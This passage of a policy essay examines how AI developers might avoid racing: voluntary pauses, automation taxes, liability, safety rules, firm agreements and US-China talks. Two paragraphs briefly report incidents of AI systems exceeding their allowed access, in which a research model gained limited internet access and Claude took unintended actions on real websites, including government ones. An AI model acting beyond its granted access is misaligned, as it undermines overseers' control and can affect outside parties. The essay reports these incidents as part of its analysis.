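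Conversely, Anthropic's new policy promises that the company will follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026.

A binding promise to match a rival could prevent a race even when a head start would win 90 percent of the market. If one firm in the table is sure that the other will copy its decision at once, it expects $22.5 million from waiting and $17.5 million from releasing early, so it waits. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and respond before it loses its customers.

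### Pauses after something went wrong

Developers have also stopped work for short periods without any promise from their rivals. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

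OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has since begun training its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a central system can now cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic also restricted internet access. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The evaluations could continue offline, so the suspension probably made them less realistic more than it delayed them, since a test without the internet reveals less about how a model behaves when it has access.

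OpenAI lost eleven days of work on its best models when it paused in September. About six weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world that November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. There is no public sign that a rival exploited any of these interruptions, but outsiders would struggle to detect an advantage gained in eleven days.

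These cases are evidence against the idea that competition always prevents a leading developer from stopping. They are weaker evidence that one could delay a finished product for a year. The pauses were short, and OpenAI's interrupted training and testing, not sales. Each company also had private reasons to act, because it was responding to its own failure, which could have damaged its computers, reputation or standing with regulators.

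OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar limits on internet access within weeks of each other, apparently without an agreement. They may have been copying each other, like the firms in the 70 percent row, or they may have had similar accidents.

### Taxing automation

A government can try to change what every rival gains from automating or rushing. In the AI Layoff Trap, each firm's rivals bear most of the spending lost to its layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would charge the firm for that part, through a tax per automated task of

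$$\tau=\ell\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the spending lost for each automated task and $N$ is the number of firms. In the earlier example with five firms, a wage of 1 and a loss of 0.35, the tax is 0.28. The cost of using AI for a task rises from 0.30 to 0.58, and each firm automates 35 percent of its tasks instead of 63 percent.

The tax weakens the first step in the argument that competition forces adoption, which is that rivals' adoption lowers a non-adopter's income. With the tax, rivals' automation costs a firm that automates nothing $9.80 for every $100 it originally spent on wages, down from $17.60 without it. Firms that automate also have less to gain from automating further.

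But the firms may still oppose the tax. Each pays $9.80 in tax per $100 of original wages. If the government returns the money to the firms in equal shares, each ends up $6.10 better off than before AI, compared with $2.20 without the tax. If the government spends the money on retraining workers, each firm ends up $3.70 worse off than before AI. Retraining could eventually make the tax smaller, because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. A universal basic income would support displaced workers, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change a firm's gain from automating one more task.

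Foreign competition is the main danger to the tax. A firm could move its automated work to a country without the tax, or lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't pay it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like the carbon charges some governments use or plan. The tax also isn't aimed at unsafe use. If it exempted any task with a person involved, firms could avoid it by paying someone just to click "approve".

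Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each industry according to the harm its firms ignore. In the industry where the damage would be four times output and firms would bear half of it, the tax would have to be about 20 percent of output in the year when firms would otherwise adopt the technology. Few regulators could calculate such rates for every industry. A single rate may let firms adopt the most dangerous uses first, since disinformation, for example, can harm democracy while making money for social media platforms.

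As an alternative, Acemoglu and Lensman propose temporarily banning the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm and letting other industries choose whether to adopt it. While the ban lasts, firms in the restricted industries don't have to worry about domestic rivals using AI.

### Safety rules and liability

The last step of the argument, from adoption to unsafe use, fails when there is a binding safety rule. If every developer has to run the same tests, none can get ahead by skipping them. Sweden made roll bars mandatory, and its farmers kept buying tractors.

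Existing AI laws are less demanding. California, New York and the European Union have begun requiring the most advanced developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. This makes it easier to catch a company that doesn't do what it said it would. But a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it can still gain an advantage over a careful rival by spending less on safety.

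Regulators could instead require evidence that a system is safe enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a scenario in which three companies race at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. In a milder scenario, it would fall from 25 to 10 percent. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. In every case the paper reports, ending the contest between the companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating.

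Some limits on developers could backfire. In the Chicago model, giving each firm less computing power always delays AGI. But when there are only a few firms, it also leaves them with less to use for safety and can make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find it more promising to have fewer firms with more resources, or a cautious public project that would lead private developers to slow down. Having fewer firms would also give each one more power, but the model covers only speed and safety.

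A country can apply its rules to everyone who sells there, including foreign companies, as the European Union does with its AI Act. But it can't control what foreign companies sell elsewhere or build for their home countries' armies. Governments may also weaken their rules because they fear falling behind. Choi and colleagues point to the American government's aim of removing "burdensome regulation" and to a European Commission proposal to delay parts of the AI Act until 2027.

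Liability leaves the timing of a release to the developer but makes a dangerous release more expensive. For a monopolist, Choi and colleagues calculate the ideal amount as

$$L=\frac{D}{1+C},$$

where $D$ is the total harm and $C$ is what consumers gain for each dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm receives a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. If it had to pay for everything, it would be too cautious.

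Liability can also stop a race. In the 90 percent row of the table, raising the liability from $100 million to $150 million makes waiting the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival does. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest catastrophes. It may also have little effect on a foreign developer with no property in the country where the harm occurs.

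### Agreements among firms

Firms that would all gain from restraint could agree on it privately, but firms outside the agreement would benefit without giving anything up. If three of the five firms in the automation example cooperate, they do best by each automating 49 percent of their tasks, while the other two continue at 63 percent. For every $100 of original wages, the cooperating firms make $3.20, up from $2.20, and the other two make $5.10. A cooperating firm that secretly returned to 63 percent would make $4.20.

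Antitrust law is another obstacle. Competitors in the United States who agree to produce less or delay their products risk breaking it, and claiming to protect the public is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

Courts have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to delay a dangerous product, because rivals can also agree to delay a safety improvement that would cost them money. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled.

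A shared technical standard is usually easier to defend legally, and tractor makers used one to put roll bars on all new tractors from 1985. AI developers could probably agree on how to test for a particular danger or report accidents. A promise not to release new models before a certain date would look much more like a cartel. The government could remove the legal doubt by ordering the delay, which would also bind developers that refused to join.

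### Agreements between governments

No national law reaches every foreign developer, so people who want binding limits on AI often look to an agreement between the United States and China. Many expect such an agreement to fail because they think each country would gain by racing, whatever the other did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. It argues that racing leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt, and makes the other country more likely to race too. If that is right, the two governments are more like the firms in the 70 percent row, each of which would wait if it trusted the other to wait.

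Countries have sometimes held back without a treaty. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people slowed down over safety or ethical concerns. Most countries do very little human genetic engineering, although it might make them more competitive, and China imprisoned someone who edited babies' genes. Biologists organized their own moratorium on early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then wrote rules for continuing them.

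Restraint can also do great harm. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example shows that economic value alone doesn't always overcome caution. But no country feared losing a war because a rival had a strep vaccine, so these cases are weaker evidence about military AI.

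In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

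None of this yet limits what a developer in either country may build or release. A limit on training or release would also need inspections or another way to detect cheating, because otherwise each government would have to trust the other's word.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, is a written agreement with more signers. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signer that delayed a model for more testing could still lose customers to Google, and the Call would not stop another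 signer from releasing first.

The alerts may be more useful than the promise of testing. When developers build similar systems, one company's accident can reveal a danger in the others' models before they make the same mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic both had trouble in 2026 with models that could reach the live internet, and an early warning from one might have helped the other.
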